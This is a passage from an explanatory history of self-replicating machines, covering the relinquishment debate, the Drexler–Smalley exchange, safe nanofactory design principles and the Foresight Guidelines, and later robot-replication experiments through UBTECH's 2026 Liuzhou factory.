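His recommendations partly address this. He called for infrared satellites to watch for unexplained hot spots, a long-term programme of defensive research, and an immediate international moratorium on building autonomous foraging replicators as hardware. The moratorium would still allow computer simulations and work on replicators that depend on outside instructions.

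### Giving up the research

In April 2000, the month Freitas dated his paper, Bill Joy proposed a much broader ban. Joy was the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and his essay reached people who would not have read a technical paper on nanomachines. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology share a "dangerous amplifying factor", self-replication. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, one robot can become many. Joy had seen runaway copying in his 25 years of work on computer networks, where at worst it brings down a network. He expected it to do far more damage in the physical world.

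He also worried that the new technologies would let small groups or even individuals cause mass destruction. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but he thought these technologies would need only knowledge. He expected the breakthrough that would make assemblers possible to come within 20 years.

Joy's argument is weaker for robots. He wrote that once an intelligent robot exists, a robot species that copies itself is only a small step away. The NASA team's work on closure suggests that the step is larger, because an intelligent robot might be able to run a chip factory but would still need to have one.

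Drexler had suggested defending the biosphere with an "active shield" of nanomachines, a kind of immune system. Joy replied that the shield might attack the biosphere itself, as immune systems sometimes attack the body. He saw only one realistic alternative, which he called relinquishment: people would stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, which were hard to develop but would have been easy for others to copy. Joy admitted that compliance would be difficult to check, because private companies were developing the new technologies and inspectors would need to see their secrets.

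Ralph Merkle answered Joy at a Stanford symposium that April. According to Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, Merkle wanted more research on whether nanotechnology favours attack or defence. Joy later asked Merkle whether biological weapons favour attack or defence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil considered the technologies inevitable and, in *Promise and Peril* (2000), called for ethical guidelines and oversight instead of a ban.

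In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle argue that relinquishment would make the world more dangerous. They expect a ban to fail and to slow down responsible researchers, who would be working on defences, more than anyone else. In an article that the Foresight Institute quoted, the law professor Glenn Reynolds gave a reason to expect a ban to fail. He wrote that small teams could do this research secretly, on small budgets and in places that are hard to find.

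The argument depends on that first claim. If a ban worked, the loss of defensive research would matter much less because there would be less to defend against. Reynolds's small secret laboratory is also hard to reconcile with Freitas's view that a biovorous replicator would take long, focused effort. A few people in hiding would probably struggle to build one, at least until ordinary industry had developed most of the parts. And a ban need not stop defensive research if, like Freitas's moratorium, it covers only foraging machines, though enforcing it would still be a problem.

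In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, Hughes (2007) credits Joy's essay with alerting many watchdog groups to these dangers. One of them, ETC, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnological research, which would also have covered work unrelated to replication.

### Smalley's objection

The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate at Rice University, believed that the machine under debate was impossible. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, he wrote that putting every atom in its place would require "magic fingers". A chemical reaction involves all the atoms around the one that moves, so an assembler would have to control many atoms at once. There is no room for that many fingers in a space a billionth of a metre across. The fingers would also be made of atoms, and the atom they carried might stick to them.

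Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His assembler would move whole reactive molecules, not single atoms, and bring them together at the right place and angle to react through ordinary chemistry. Cells already do something similar when ribosomes make proteins by joining small molecules in the order their instructions specify.

The two continued the argument in letters published in *Chemical & Engineering News* as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). According to the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, Smalley now accepted that an assembler could use something like enzymes or ribosomes to do precise chemistry. But he saw a new difficulty, because the enzymes he had in mind need water, and living things cannot make steel or silicon crystals with them. He also insisted that pushing two molecules together is not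 enough to make them react as intended.

Drexler answered that his machines would need neither enzymes nor water. They would work more like a factory, with computer-controlled conveyors and positioning devices. Smalley replied that without enzymes the machines would again depend on mechanical fingers, and that the chemistry would not work.

Piquepaille noted at the time in *Nanotechnology* that the two men still disagreed after four letters. The New Atlantis (2004) sided with Drexler and wrote that nobody had sustained a scientific case against him, but that does not prove him right. Neither man could point to an experiment that settled whether a machine can guide a wide range of reactions without water, reliably enough to make all its own parts.

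Smalley's objection applies to the hard, dry machines that were supposed to outcompete bacteria. It would not rule out all replicators, since bacteria replicate in water with enzymes. Grey goo would not have been likely even if Drexler had won the argument, because an assembler could still have depended on a clean chamber and purified molecules. The exchange did not establish whether one could break down natural material such as leaves. Drexler was moving away from free-roaming machines by then. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (June 2004) reported his view that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines.

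## 2000–2006: Designing manufacturing machines without the dangerous capabilities

Drexler's alternative to free-roaming machines was a factory, which he had outlined in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. The factory takes in a solution of small organic molecules, then sorts and orients them. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes ten stages in which progressively larger machines assemble progressively larger pieces, producing an object of roughly 1 kg and 20 cm across in about an hour.

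In *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), Drexler and Chris Phoenix used this kind of factory to argue that manufacturers could get the full benefit of molecular machines without building any that could survive in the wild. Phoenix was director of research at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a non-profit that studied the technology's dangers.

### Why a factory would be enough

At the million atoms a second that Drexler assumed in 1986, a single molecular arm would need about 1.6 billion years to build a gram of diamond. Useful output therefore takes an enormous number of arms, which Drexler then expected to get from machines that copied themselves. The 2004 argument starts from the premise that a factory can provide the arms instead. In *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, Phoenix (2003) had already described a factory made of many small fabricators and concluded that it should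 be able to duplicate itself.

If an owner had such a factory build a second one in a day, then had each of them build another the next day, and so on, there would be 1,024 factories after ten days. The paper therefore calls this kind of manufacturing exponential. But it is only autoproduction, because people would have to plug in every new factory, supply it with chemicals and order the next one.

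The second premise is that the factory depends on people for refined feedstock, instructions and a fixed frame that holds its machines in place. The paper's press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths*, describes the whole factory as no more mobile than a desktop printer. An arm pulled out of it would be "as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket".

A free-range replicator would have to operate without any of this help, so adding a single ability to a nanofactory would not make it dangerous. For example, a nanofactory that gained the ability to move would lose its only source of acetylene if it moved away.

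The last premise is that adding all the missing abilities would make the factory worse at its job. Equipment for digesting leaves, keeping out rain and moving about would add to its mass but not to its output. If this equipment made up half of each machine, a competitor who bought acetylene in cylinders would get twice as much production machinery for the same mass. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) concluded that there is "no incentive for anyone to do the difficult engineering work" that a runaway replicator would require.

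This is convincing for a factory that stands indoors next to its supplies, but less so for machines that work where deliveries are difficult. Moore wanted his artificial plants to live on seawater and sunlight, and the NASA team wanted its factory to run on lunar soil, so both had good reasons to include foraging. The Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with threats to human survival, argues that a runaway replicator would be easier to design for space than for Earth, and suggests that self-replicating asteroid miners might escape by accident.

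The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Gray Goo Is A Small Issue* (2003) says a factory could not acquire these abilities by accident, and compares the nanofactory to a drill press or a lathe, which cannot run wild. The comparison seems fair. A random fault would have to produce several complicated subsystems that worked together. Gradual evolution would not make this much easier, because a partial digestive system is useless to a machine that runs on acetylene, and people would decide which factories to duplicate. Still, nobody has built a nanofactory, so "no risk" is a strong claim.

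### Five capabilities in one small package

The Center also listed five things grey goo would need, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes: mobility, shell, control, metabolism and fabrication. One machine would have to combine all five and still be small enough to make an outbreak hard to clean up.

Mobility is the ability to travel through the environment. Without it, copies would pile up around the first machine and run out of material. A machine the size of a bacterium could drift on wind or water without using energy, but it could not control where it landed. To move towards material, it would need sensors, propulsion and the energy to run them. Most factory robots are fixed in place. The mobile ones can cross a warehouse, but they need a clear floor and a charging point.

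The shell is a thin barrier that keeps out ultraviolet light and unwanted chemicals. The machinery inside would handle highly reactive molecules, and a stray molecule of water or oxygen could ruin the work. But the shell also needs openings to let food in and to let waste and finished copies out. Phoenix's *Worse Than Gray Goo*, from The Kurzweil Library, includes these chemical and mechanical openings among the things that would make grey goo very hard to build. A factory robot has covers against dust and splashes, but the building around it provides most of its protection. A nanofactory would have a case and take in only purified chemicals.

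The machine's control system needs a complete set of blueprints and a computer to interpret them, which take up a lot of room at this scale. The DNA of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, a compact blueprint of about 4.6 million letter pairs, contains some 300 million atoms at roughly 65 atoms per pair. Freitas's smallest biovorous machine would have only 70 million atoms in total. A factory robot's controller has plenty of memory, but its task program contains no instructions for building the robot.

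Metabolism turns whatever the machine finds into simple feedstock. A nanofactory that runs on acetylene has to handle only one kind of molecule, which has four atoms. A leaf contains cellulose, lignin, proteins, salts and a lot of water, so a machine that used leaves would need different tools to break down each of the large molecules and a way to get rid of the atoms it could not use. It would also have to get its power from the leaves or from sunlight. A factory robot has no metabolism because it gets electricity through a cable and finished parts from a conveyor.

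Fabrication turns the feedstock into new machines. Designers cannot leave it out of a nanofactory, because it is the factory's purpose, but they can divide it among many tiny fabricators that stop working when removed from the factory. A welding arm does only a small part of fabrication, because it joins parts that other machines have made.

A nanofactory therefore has fabrication, and its case partly serves as a shell. A welding arm has none of the five in full. The Lifeboat Foundation points out that bacteria have all of them. The list helps readers judge how far a machine is from grey goo, but not how much work it would take to add each missing item.

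### Four design choices

Freitas and Merkle treated capabilities like these as choices for the designer. Their map of possible replicators covers 137 design properties. In *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) calls each property a potential control point, where engineers could add a safety feature or a way to switch the machine off.

In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, they write that designers can make manufacturing systems inherently safe by restricting several properties together, and they name four:

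- **Control autonomy** depends on whether the machine carries its own instructions or receives them from outside.
- **Nutrition** is what the machine can use as material and fuel.
- **Mobility** is how freely it can move.
- **Immutability** is its resistance to changes that its descendants could inherit.

Immutability, which has no equivalent among the Center's five capabilities, matters because a safe machine could have unsafe descendants. Von Neumann had wanted his machines to be able to evolve, but Freitas and Merkle call a replicator inherently safe only if it can neither survive mutation nor evolve, and does not compete with living things for resources.

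### How the broadcast architecture works

The best-known way to restrict control autonomy is the broadcast architecture, in which the machines hold no blueprint and act only on instructions sent from outside. Suppose a tank contains 1,000 molecular arms and a supply of feedstock. Copying would go roughly like this:

1. A computer outside the tank stores the whole program for building one arm.
2. It transmits the program one movement at a time, as electrical signals or as sound.
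3. Every arm carries out each movement as it arrives, without storing the program.
4. At the end of the program, each arm has built another arm with its own receiver, and all 2,000 can take part in the next round.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* lists three advantages: the arms can be smaller and simpler, operators can quickly switch them to building something else, and the system is inherently safe. The reduction in size could be large. The simplest example in J. Storrs Hall's *Architectural Considerations for Self-Replicating Manufacturing Systems* is a robot arm whose controller is just a radio-style receiver. Hall says an arm that Drexler designed has 4 million atoms, not counting its base or gripper. In 1986, Drexler estimated that a whole assembler with its own computer would have 150 million.

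Broadcast-controlled machines are safer because they stop when the signal stops. An ordinary off-switch works only if its signal reaches the machine and the machine responds. If machines with their own blueprints copied themselves every 1,000 seconds, and operators took an hour to fix a faulty off-switch, the population would grow twelvefold. Broadcast-controlled machines would not finish even one more copy after the transmitter failed. Freitas and Merkle mention a similar safeguard in the rules of BattleBots, a televised contest between armed robots. If the remote control stops transmitting, the robot must cut power to its motors and weapons within one second.

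A broadcast also avoids the weakness of the lunar factory's override, which a copying error could disable in all later generations. An arm without a working receiver cannot build anything. Freitas and Merkle apply the same principle to machines that copy themselves by inspecting their own parts. They recommend spreading the controls throughout the machine, so that offspring without them do not work.

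Cells contain something similar. The nucleus sends out messenger molecules, and up to ten million ribosomes use them as instructions to make proteins. If the messages don't reach the ribosomes, the cell stops making proteins and cannot replicate. Freitas and Merkle cite an experiment in which a molecule that blocks one type of message cut production of the corresponding protein by 98%. But the cell as a whole carries its own blueprint, so it does not depend on a broadcast from outside.

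An engineer who put the transmitter, the program and the arms into one mobile shell would have built an artificial cell. *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* objects that a system with a broadcast architecture still replicates itself at some level, and that a defect in the mechanism restraining it could be catastrophic. The objection is correct if the arms can also build and run transmitters. If people keep the only transmitter, the arms depend on those people no matter how many arms there are.

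Freitas and Merkle also expect machines to be safer when the broadcast instructions are less abstract. An arm needs almost no stored information to follow "move two nanometres to the left", but one that could carry out "build another arm" would already have to contain most of the blueprint, and the broadcast would be little more than a start signal. Detailed instructions are also a risk if someone records them or captures the transmitter, so the Foresight Guidelines, a set of voluntary rules for the field, recommend encrypting them.

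### Vitamins and scrambled blueprints

Designers can restrict nutrition in a similar way. In the "vitamin architecture", they deliberately leave a gap in the machine's closure, so that the machine needs some substance or part that does not exist in nature. People can then cap the number of copies by limiting the supply, but anyone who stole a million of these parts could make a million copies.

A less drastic restriction is to build machines that can use only simple feedstock. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* recommends hydrocarbons such as acetylene or butane, because a machine that can use nothing else does not compete with living things for carbon. People would have to refine the feedstock and deliver it to the machines.

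Immutability is harder to achieve because even a very accurate copying process makes many errors if it runs often enough. If a blueprint has 10 million bits and the machine miscopies one bit in a billion, about 1% of copies contain an error. In Drexler's bottle of 69 billion machines, nearly 700 million would have a faulty blueprint.

Some of these faulty copies could still reproduce, like von Neumann's machine with an error in unit D. The Foresight Guidelines suggest encrypting the blueprint so that any copying error scrambles the decoded version, leaving the faulty copy unable to build anything. This would also protect an off-switch if its description is part of the same encrypted blueprint.

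Encryption does not prevent every kind of inheritance, however. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives the example of a defective lever that still works but causes the same defect in every lever it helps to make. The defect would pass from one generation to the next without appearing in the blueprint. The book quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who suggested auditing a design to check whether any likely mutation leads to a different machine that also works. Such an audit can only cover the mutations that the auditors think of.

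Plant breeders have some practical experience with restricting replication. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, early attempts to stop genetically modified crops from spreading their genes had only limited success. In a later, more sophisticated method, researchers inserted a gene into tobacco that stops seeds from germinating and, by crossbreeding, added a second gene that suppresses the first. The resulting plants can reproduce among themselves, but if they cross with ordinary tobacco, the two genes separate and the seeds do not grow. A manufacturer of artificial replicators would have one advantage over plant breeders, because it could choose a design with no wild relatives.

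### The Foresight Guidelines

Drexler, Merkle and others began drafting the Foresight Guidelines at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. They modeled them on the US National Institutes of Health's rules for genetic engineering, which privately funded researchers also followed, though they did not have to. The June 2000 version includes the general principle that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". Its more detailed rules match the design choices fairly closely.

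| Property to restrict | Example of a safe design | Closest rule in the 2000 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Control autonomy | Arms that follow a broadcast | Make devices depend on transmissions in order to replicate |
| Nutrition | A machine that needs an artificial vitamin | Make devices depend completely on one artificial fuel or on vitamins that no natural environment contains |
| Mobility | Fabricators fixed inside a factory | Route control signals through the whole device so that its parts do not work separately |
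| Immutability | A blueprint that one error will scramble | Encrypt the blueprint so that any replication error randomises it |

The guidelines also recommend recording every replication and setting dates on which devices stop working. A termination date would help if the other controls failed, but like them, it would have to be copied intact into each new device.

The Foresight Institute issued version 4 in 2004 as a set of scorecards for researchers, companies and governments to give themselves up to five points per rule. Its writers had by then read Phoenix and Drexler's paper, and the new version goes further. Designers of molecular manufacturing systems should use no self-replicating machines at all. If anyone builds one, it must need something available "only where deliberately provided", such as information, a component or an exotic source of energy.

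The guidelines remained voluntary. Zyvex, where Freitas and Merkle worked, became the first company to support them in June 2000. In May 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of safe nanotechnology, including self-replicating machines and their release into nature. The final law limited the study to whether molecular self-assembly was feasible for making materials and devices. Jacobstein, who wrote the later versions of the guidelines, acknowledged that open discussion of long-term risks and regulation had made it hard to win acceptance for them.

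### Deliberate misuse

All these measures depend on the designer wanting the machine to be safe. Someone who wants a free-range replicator could leave out the encryption and the vitamins and work on the five capabilities. Phoenix and Drexler accepted that people could build such a machine, though "with great difficulty and little incentive", and they wanted governments to prohibit it. Jacobstein also admitted that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get round most guidelines and built-in controls.

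The Center saw almost no military or commercial value in grey goo, since its owner could not aim or stop it, but thought blackmailers might use it. It also worried about irresponsible hobbyists, because so many people had written computer viruses for the challenge. But a computer virus runs on existing hardware, whereas the builder of grey goo would have to supply all the hardware, including a working metabolism and a shell.

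A nanofactory would make part of that work easier, because it could produce molecular parts cheaply and accurately and its owner would not have to work out how to fabricate them. Phoenix and Drexler's argument shows that the factory is safe, but covers little of what people might build with it. Freitas and Merkle wanted to ban the most dangerous systems and regulate the rest according to risk, as governments do with fireworks and explosives. But unlike a firework, a general-purpose nanofactory could switch from making harmless products to making weapons within a day.

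The Center hoped to solve this by controlling the factories. In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, Phoenix and Treder (2003) proposed a relatively large, self-contained factory under central control, which they thought people could use widely without danger. Mike Treder, the Center's executive director, warned in IEET's *A Time to Prepare* that attempts to restrict the technology might create a black market, and that small, uncontrolled nanofactories would be "very easy to smuggle, and fully dangerous".

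Phoenix and Drexler both considered ordinary weapons a greater danger than runaway machines, because weapons would be easier to build and governments would be more likely to pay for them. Phoenix added that people would find it easier to justify using controllable weapons. If 1,024 factories each produced 1 kg of weapons an hour, the output of Drexler's 1992 factory, they would make about 25 tonnes a day, and none of those weapons would have to copy itself. Replacing free-roaming assemblers with factories removes the risk of runaway copying but keeps the rapid growth in production, which could start an arms race.

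Later assessments from outside the field have been similar. In *Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, the grant-maker Coefficient Giving expects the technology to make new weapons substantially easier to develop and mass-produce. It notes that someone would have to design grey goo deliberately, and is highly uncertain whether that is possible.

### Is self-replication a good measure of risk?

In *Self-replicating machines and risk*, the Foresight Institute rejected self-replication as a measure of risk. It gave the example of a nanofactory that can copy itself from ready-made blocks, while a more capable version that makes the blocks from acetylene cannot copy itself.

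Phoenix and Drexler's argument is compatible with most of this. Self-replication is something a machine can do when it has the right capabilities and supplies, rather than one of the Center's five capabilities. A machine needs only assembly to replicate in a factory that gets finished blocks, but it would need all five capabilities to replicate in a forest. The block-assembling factory therefore shows only that machines with very different needs can be called "self-replicating".

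Owning both versions would not lead to runaway growth either. Neither can make another acetylene machine, so the block-assembling factories could multiply only as fast as the existing acetylene machine supplied them with blocks.

The objection is more damaging to rules that refer to self-replication by name. The 2004 guidelines define a self-replicating machine as one that contains enough fabrication equipment and instructions to build devices like itself. The definition doesn't mention where the materials come from. A block-assembling factory that carries its own plans would fit it, so a company following the guidelines would avoid building one. The acetylene version would not fit the definition, although it carries the greater risk of abuse.

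The principle from 2000 works better for accidents, because it depends on whether a machine can replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Neither version can, so both pass. The principle does not cover abuse. To assess that risk, regulators would have to look at what people could make with each machine and how quickly they could build more copies of it. A factory's ability to make other factories still matters to that assessment, even if people help at every step.

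The reference to a natural environment leaves one gap, because people also fill their surroundings with refined materials and energy. Cassettes of blocks would be a strong restriction if only a few laboratories had them and kept them locked up. But if every household had a stack, a mobile machine that could find and open them could replicate without anyone's permission. Mains electricity has already spread in this way. Almost no building had it in 1880, but today a machine could plug itself in almost anywhere in an industrial country.

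## 2005–2026: Robots that build robots

In 2005 a laboratory at Cornell University built a robot from plastic cubes. It could assemble a copy of itself from supplied parts, the first step in the NASA team's Phase A.

### Cubes that stack cubes

*Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005) describes work with the engineer Hod Lipson on robots made entirely of identical modules. According to Weiss in *Science News*, each module is a fist-sized cube containing a microprocessor, a motor and electromagnets. The cube's two plastic halves swivel against each other along a diagonal plane, so a tower of cubes can bend like an arm and use its magnets to pick up another cube.

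A robot made of four stacked cubes copied itself in about two and a half minutes. People intervened only to restock two feeding points with cubes, according to the caption of the published figure. The Engineer reported that the robot drew electricity through contacts in the table.

If every copy had kept copying itself at that speed, one robot would have become almost 17 million within an hour, and the experimenters would have needed to supply about 67 million cubes. The robot could copy itself this quickly only because people had already made all the parts that are difficult to make. Lipson told The Engineer that self-replication is a continuum rather than something a machine either does or doesn't do. *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* places the cubes near the simple end of that continuum, with Penrose's wooden blocks, because joining ready-made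 modules is only one part of self-construction.

The Cornell robot also found its cubes in the same two places every time. In the same year, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked on replication from parts that arrive at random, as they do in von Neumann's thought experiment. *Machines making other machines* (2005), a report on that work, calls the physical replicators of the time "both delicate and rare".

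### A printer that prints printer parts

RepRap, a project that Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath in 2004, took the opposite approach, with a machine that makes parts but does not assemble them. The machine is a 3D printer that lays down thin layers of molten plastic, which harden into door handles, sandals or components for another printer.

The Engineer's *Machine copies itself* describes how a prototype made most of its own plastic parts, which Vik Olliver, a team member in New Zealand, assembled. The first complete "child" followed in Bath on 29 May 2008, according to RepRap's website. Rae reports in the magazine *Engineer Live* that the child produced a "grandchild" shortly after it was itself assembled. Sells's doctoral thesis on the printer's mechanical design, *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, also records that the child replicated.

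The RepRap printer is an example of autoproduction because a person had to load the plastic, buy the motors and electronics, and screw everything together. The project said the machine could make 70% of itself and hoped to raise that share by printing electric circuits, though not the chips. The rest therefore included the same vitamin parts that had troubled the NASA team.

*RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) estimated that about 4,500 of the machines existed after two and a half years. Growth from one machine to 4,500 takes about 12 doublings, or one every eleven weeks. But that rate measures the design's popularity more than its ability to replicate, because people could also make the parts in other ways. Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016) describes one of the first RepRaps in the United States, which was built from pieces of cut acrylic at a workshop the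 writer belonged to.

In 2016, a Hackaday writer thought that only a tiny fraction of RepRap owners had ever printed another printer, because a mass-produced one cost much less. This supports Phoenix and Drexler's argument that self-sufficiency is a commercial handicap. RepRap's designers published everything an owner needed to make a copy, but most owners still preferred to buy from a factory that specialised in making printers.

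### Frog cells that gather frog cells

The longest run of generations in these experiments came from living tissue. Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021), in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, took stem cells from early frog embryos. Over five days, these cells clump into a ball of about 3,000 cells covered in tiny beating hairs. The ball swims for 10 to 14 days on energy stored in the egg and then falls apart. Journalists and researchers call these balls xenobots, after the frog's Latin name, *Xenopus laevis*.

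The team put 12 balls into a dish 6 cm across with about 60,000 loose stem cells. As the balls swam, they happened to push loose cells into piles. A pile of at least 50 cells could grow into a new swimming ball within five days. No offspring formed in dishes without balls, so the swimming caused the copying.

Each round took about a week. The experimenters then moved the offspring to a new dish with more loose cells, and they regularly changed the fluid to prevent contamination. In four of the five trials, the balls produced one generation of offspring, and in the fifth they produced two. The offspring became smaller and fewer each time until they were too small to swim.

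To get more generations, the team used an evolutionary algorithm, a program that tries random designs, keeps the best and varies them. It tested body shapes in a simulated dish, and the best shape the researchers could make was a C whose narrow mouth traps loose cells. They shaped real tissue into Cs by hand. In three trials, their lineages lasted an average of three generations and at most four, although a fungus ended one trial early.

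The C-shaped parents produced ball-shaped offspring, however, because the DNA in their frog cells contains no instructions for the C shape. The better shape existed only in the researchers' computer and in the first generation, so later generations could not inherit it or improve on it, whereas the offspring of von Neumann's machine could inherit their parent's design.

Kriegman and colleagues also simulated a possible use for such replicators, in which swarms pushed wires around in half-finished circuits and sometimes switched on a light by accident. The paper discusses this under the heading "exponential utility", but the number of lights grew with the square of the time. Running the simulation ten times as long would give about 100 times as many lights, whereas exponential growth would eventually give far more.

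Some developmental biologists object that xenobots are neither robots nor engineered. In *Biological Robots*, Douglas Blackiston, who helped make them, calls this objection too narrow. He accepts that the material is what biologists have long called an animal cap, a region of the embryo that normally becomes skin and nerve tissue. For a comparison with industrial robots, it matters more that xenobots multiply only in a dish of loose frog stem cells, which are not found in ponds.

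### Blocks, bars and a keyboard

A group at MIT wanted robots that could build large structures without large machines. *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms* (Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues, 2022) begins by calculating how much time self-replication would save. Suppose one small robot builds a cube from blocks that it fetches one at a time. If the cube's sides double in length, the robot needs eight times as many blocks and has to carry each one about twice as far, so the job takes about 16 times as long.

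If the robot first copies itself, so that the number of robots doubles when the length of the sides doubles, the job takes only eight times as long. If the robots also build bigger robots, which carry many blocks in one trip, it takes four times as long. In the group's simulations, bigger swarms always finished sooner, but each robot contributed less. For a finely detailed cone, the most efficient swarms had only one robot of the largest size.

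The group built the hardware for a small robot that moves like an inchworm on a lattice of blocks about 10 cm wide. The blocks conduct electricity and hold together with magnets. To make a copy, the robot would work roughly as follows:

1. It anchors a base, made of a gripper and a control unit, to the lattice.
2. It picks up an elbow joint or another part that its gripper can hold.
3. It uses that part to pick up a wrist or gripper, which it cannot hold directly.
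4. It adds the combined piece to the base and repeats the process until the new robot can walk away.

Abdel-Rahman and colleagues demonstrated this sequence in a simulation, so the paper's title describes more than the hardware achieved. The parts include servo motors from Hitec, circuit boards from PCBWay, microcontrollers and lithium batteries. A central computer plans the construction and assigns each robot one task at a time. Like the arms in a broadcast architecture, the robots carry no blueprint, though each one stores the steps for its current task.

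Lipson returned to the subject at Columbia University in *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025). The paper defines robot metabolism as growth in which a robot gets only energy and robot parts from outside, and physical help only from robots made of the same parts. Each part is a motorised bar with a magnet at each end. It extends from 28 to 43 cm, weighs 280 grams and costs more than $200 in materials.

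A single bar can only crawl forwards and backwards. Six can join into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base, which moves by toppling over. A tetrahedron that picks up a seventh bar can use it as a walking stick to get down a slope about two-thirds faster.

The group came closest to replication in an experiment where one of these seven-bar robots stood on a slotted platform. It lowered its stick through the slot and lifted one corner of a flat arrangement of six bars, which then closed up into a tetrahedron. This took about ten minutes. The group tried various set-ups over 61 trials, and the final set-up produced three tetrahedrons in ten attempts.

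The new robot had only six bars, so it would have needed to find a seventh before it could lift anything in the same way. A person also controlled all the bars with a keyboard, so the system lacked what the NASA team called information closure. The definition of robot metabolism excludes physical help but allows this kind.

To find out what the bars might do without a skilled operator, the group ran 2,000 simulations of 20 minutes each, with the bars moving at random. A flat six-bar shape formed in 44% of the runs, but a tetrahedron never did. Wyder and colleagues conclude that the bars could "grow" by chance given enough time. That is possible in principle, but the simulation does not show how long it would take.

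The table compares what each machine got from its surroundings.

| Machine | Energy | Supplied parts | Control | Most generations shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell cubes | Contacts in the table | Complete cubes | Processors in the cubes | One |
| RepRap printer | Mains electricity | Plastic, motors, electronics | Design files and a person who assembles the parts | Two |
| Xenobots | Stores from the frog's egg | Loose stem cells | None during swimming; people move the offspring | Four |
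| MIT inchworm robot | Batteries and charging stations | Blocks, joints, grippers and control units | Central computer | None in hardware |
| Columbia bars | Batteries | Complete bars | Person at a keyboard | One, without its seventh bar |

Only RepRap shaped raw material into parts, while the other machines got their parts ready-made, as in Phase A. None of them could cause an outbreak, because each stops multiplying when people stop restocking the table, the dish or the printer.

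### What the robots do in Liuzhou

UBTECH, a Chinese manufacturer of humanoid robots, advertises its new factory in the southern city of Liuzhou with the slogan "robots build robots". Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports that production started on 12 September 2026. The company plans to make more than 10,000 robots a year there, one every ten minutes. UBTECH and the German company Siemens jointly developed the software that schedules production and deliveries.

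At one robot every ten minutes, 10,000 robots would take about 1,670 hours, or 208 eight-hour shifts, so the two figures fit a factory that works one shift on most weekdays. Sözcü's *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu* says that both are design targets and that UBTECH has not shown it can sustain this rate for a year.

The factory is planned to finish a robot every ten minutes, but each one takes much longer to build. Testing alone takes more than four hours per robot, so at full speed at least 24 robots would be under test at any moment. The ten-minute interval doesn't measure how quickly robots could double their own number, which would depend on how many robots work in the factory and how much of the whole job they do, including making parts.

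UBTECH's own robots do a small share of the work at its Liuzhou factory. Its wheeled Cruzr robots unload pallets, stack goods and carry materials alongside people. According to Sözcü, special machines, robot arms and people still do most of the precision assembly. Each humanoid contains more than 2,000 screws, which workers tighten with the help of robot arms, according to Kiến Thức's *UBTECH mở nhà máy, cứ 10 phút ra một robot hình người*. At full speed, the factory would have to fasten more than three screws every second.

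The factory's closure is lower still, because it mainly assembles parts made elsewhere. Sözcü lists batteries, motors, gearboxes, bearings, sensors and electronics among the parts that Chinese manufacturers can supply. Antena 3's *„Roboți care construiesc roboți”. Cum arată prima fabrică AI de roboți umanoizi* quotes an interview with UBTECH's vice-president, Pang Jianxin, who considers his company's mass production inseparable from China's supply chain.

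Each of these parts has its own supply chain. An electric motor needs copper wire and usually magnets, which often contain rare-earth metals that must be mined and refined. A battery needs refined lithium or some other reactive material, and a chip needs a factory far more complicated than the one in Liuzhou. A humanoid that could assemble another humanoid without help would still depend on all these industries.

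The Foresight Institute's block-assembling nanofactory could at least make another nanofactory. UBTECH's robots do not make pallets, test rigs or factory buildings, so even an unlimited supply of parts would not give the company a second factory.

### Capacity, sales and orders

UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, before the factory opened. Gasgoo reports this as a 1,947% increase, which implies sales of about 45 in the same period of 2025. At the 2026 rate, the company would sell about 1,800 a year, less than a fifth of the factory's planned capacity. It lost 339 million yuan in those six months, 23% less than a year earlier, according to Gasgoo's *UBTech Reports 1.27 Billion Yuan in First-Half Revenue* (2026).

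In October, UBTECH announced a joint venture with C&D, a Chinese supply-chain and property company. Global Times' *Chinese robot upstart sets goal of selling at least 10,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the venture aims to sell at least 10,000 humanoids by 2030. The Liuzhou factory could build that many in a year at full capacity.

Larger sales figures depend on which robots are counted as humanoids. UBTECH says it sold 16,123 in the first half of 2026, including smaller models. Its competitor AgiBot shipped 9,700 in the same period and puts its share of the world market at 43.1%, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That share implies a world total of about 22,500, but the two companies' figures alone add up to almost 26,000. AgiBot got the 43.1% figure from the research company Counterpoint, which must therefore leave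 out many of the robots that UBTECH calls humanoids.

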